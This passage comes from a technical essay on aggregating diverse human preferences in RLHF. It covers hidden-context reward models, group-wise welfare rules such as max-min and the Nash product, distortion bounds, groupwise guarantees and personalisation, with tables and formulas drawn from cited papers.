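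Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. They tested this on Bai and colleagues' comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, they measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer:

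| Reward model | Prefers harmful answer (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard, both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Range of scores, using the mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Range of scores, using the lowest 1% | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The method in the last row is a kind of worst-case objective without group labels, since it judges an answer by how it looks in the least favourable context. It cut failures by about half compared with the standard model, but lowered accuracy by 2 points. The same caution would also count against the Pell Grant information, because most students would rather not see it.

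### Keeping the groups apart

Zhong and colleagues instead record which group each comparison came from, learn a reward for each group, and only then apply a welfare rule. In their example, half of the population values three answers at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pair of answers splits the pooled comparisons evenly, so a single reward model can't identify the middle answer as a compromise. With separate rewards, both max-min and the Nash product select it. (The average is indifferent, because all three answers average ½. So is anyone who would accept a coin toss between the two extremes, which gives each half ½ in expectation. Zhong and colleagues consider only policies without such randomness here.)

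Their algorithm assumes that the groups' rewards depend on a few shared features, and it judges each policy by the least favourable rewards that are still consistent with the data. This guards against estimation error and is separate from the choice of welfare rule. With $M$ groups, $n$ comparisons per group, $d$ original features and $r$ shared ones, the welfare lost through estimation error is at most of the order of

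$$C^* \sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The factor $C^*$ is large when the data say little about the answers that the best policy would give. The bound has the same form for the average, the Nash product and max-min, so statistics gives little reason to prefer one of them. With unequal groups, $n$ is the size of the smallest group's data.

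In a simulation with 24 groups of three types and no language model, the method came closer to the maximum Nash welfare than a separate estimate for each group did. Two pooled reward models, including one that gave every group equal weight, stayed far from the maximum however much data they had, because no single reward could describe three conflicting types.

The guarantee also assumes that people report their preferences honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting can reward people for misreporting. Max-min may be especially vulnerable, because it gives more weight to a group that looks badly served. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapt a method from auctions, charging raters a payment that makes honesty their best strategy. Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship, which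 picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but in the example with three styles it would choose A 90% of the time and leave the minority with an average of 2.2 points.

### Distortion

Comparisons give little information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by distortion, the ratio of attainable to actual welfare, which the coffee study also used. They average welfare over all users and take the worst ratio over all populations.

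They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that someone prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability $\sigma(s\,[u(x)-u(y)])$. The number $s$ measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. (The papers call it $\beta$, a letter that elsewhere stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

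however many people take part. The last column below is their upper limit for RLHF without a KL constraint, which is the square of this bound.

| $s$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

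The problem gets worse when people choose more reliably, because how often they choose against their own preference indicates how little was at stake.

Their proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. With $s=5$, suppose 19.9% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining 80.1% get 0.1 from every answer except the special one. Each comparison then comes out 50 to 50, so it's impossible to tell from the data which answer is special. Yet the special answer gives an average utility of 0.199, about two and a half times the 0.080 from any other. Group labels would resolve this case, because the minority's comparisons alone would be enough to identify its favourite.

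One method reaches the lower limit. Nash learning (which has nothing to do with the Nash product beyond the name) looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. It therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy $\pi^*$ that has the highest average utility. If $W$ is average utility and $\ell_s = (\sigma(s)-\tfrac12)/s$, the shape of the sigmoid curve gives

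$$0 \;\le\; \text{win rate} - \tfrac12 \;\le\; s\big[\tfrac14 W(\pi) - \ell_s W(\pi^*)\big],$$

so $W(\pi^*)/W(\pi)$ is at most $1/(4\ell_s)$, which equals the lower limit. The policy may have to choose at random between answers. For leaderboards and other cases that need a single winner, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, does well among rules without randomness.

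### RLHF as a decent utilitarian aligner

Gölz and colleagues found that, with a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks two other answers in the wrong order, and the KL constraint lets the policy choose only between those two.

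*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. It studies RLHF with clipping, which limits the size of the fitted rewards before the policy is trained on them. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two distributions. In a case the paper treats as representative, distortion grows in proportion to $sB$, apart from logarithmic factors. If no answer is more than 100 times as common in one distribution as in the other, $B$ is about 4.6.

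When the distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to $s$, as it does for the best possible method. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* adds that this holds for $s \ge 1$ with unlimited comparisons, and that the bound matches the optimum only up to a constant factor. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss relatively moderate when the distributions differ, unless the mismatch is extreme.

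This is a good reason to collect comparisons on the model's own answers, and it weakens the claim that RLHF must fail when users disagree. But it doesn't answer Chakraborty and colleagues' objection, because a policy with the highest possible average can still leave a small group with nothing.

### A guarantee for every group

The October 2026 paper on groupwise guarantees sets a more demanding goal than a high minimum, because it compares each group's result with what that group's own best fixed mix of answers would achieve. This resembles minimax regret, but the method can aim for low regret in every group at once because it gives different groups different answers.

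The method learns one mix of answers per group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for all the groups they belong to. It requires the groups to be known in advance and each user's memberships to be available in both training and use. Under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, every group's distortion falls to at most the limit in the table above as the number of comparisons grows. No method can improve on that limit if the group labels are unrelated to people's preferences.

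The guarantee is much stronger if members of a group mostly agree. Suppose $s=5$ and a group's best fixed mix gives its members an average utility of 0.80, only 0.05 below what they would get from their individual favourites. The group then loses at most another 0.08, so its distortion is at most about 1.11 instead of 2.53.

The bounds for limited data are less encouraging. With $m$ possible answers to a prompt, $K$ groups and $T$ comparisons in all, the margin by which a group could prefer some other fixed mix shrinks roughly as

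$$\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\,(\tau + \log (K/\delta))}{T p_k}},$$

where $p_k$ is the group's share of users and $\tau$ the KL limit. Using the paper's full formula with six answers, six groups, $\tau=0.5$ and 95% confidence, I get a requirement of about 325,000 comparisons from a group with a tenth of the users to keep rivals below a 55% win rate. That is for a single prompt.

 

In practice the method needs far less. Besides using the coffee ratings, the researchers had a language model play sixteen kinds of reader and rate six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. With about 1,500 simulated respondents, the method's distortion in the worst-served group was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for choosing answers at random. Random choice did badly partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. One model playing sixteen roles is probably more predictable than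 real readers, so the coffee study is the better evidence.

### Personalisation and its limits

The simplest argument for personalisation uses two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy shared by both types has an average welfare of ½, whichever welfare rule selects it, while a policy that can depend on the user's type reaches 1. Much of the conflict between the average and max-min comes from requiring one answer for everybody.

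Park and colleagues take this down to individuals. One person's comparisons are usually too few to train a reward model, so they learn a set of features from everyone's data and a short list of weights for each person:

$$r_i(x,y) = \langle \psi(x,y), \theta_i \rangle.$$

If $\psi$ has ten features, the model has to learn only ten numbers about each new user. If even that is too much to learn, the method learns one reward per cluster of people, as MaxMin-RLHF does. The method assumes that people differ in how they weigh the same features, and that the training users are varied enough to reveal all of those features.

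Sorensen and colleagues set out other possibilities in a 2024 roadmap for pluralistic alignment. A model could present the range of reasonable views in one answer, let users steer it towards a perspective, or give each answer as often as the population does. With steering, users can say what they want, so the model doesn't have to guess from their age or nationality.

A model still needs a common default, because new users have told it nothing. An average-based default is easier to defend if the people it suits badly can change it with one instruction, because their loss is then small and brief. But a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't ask the chatbot to mention it. Developers therefore have a reason to give extra weight to groups that lose a lot under the default and are unlikely to correct it.

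Other choices have to be the same for every user. Although a model can use simpler words for some people than for others, it can't sensibly let each user decide whether it will help to stalk a neighbour. Zhong and colleagues keep to a single collective policy and leave others to decide which groups count and how much. For rules that apply to every user, that decision has to include people who never use the model. The neighbour may not appear in the preference data, in which case neither the average nor the minimum over groups of raters accounts for the harm.
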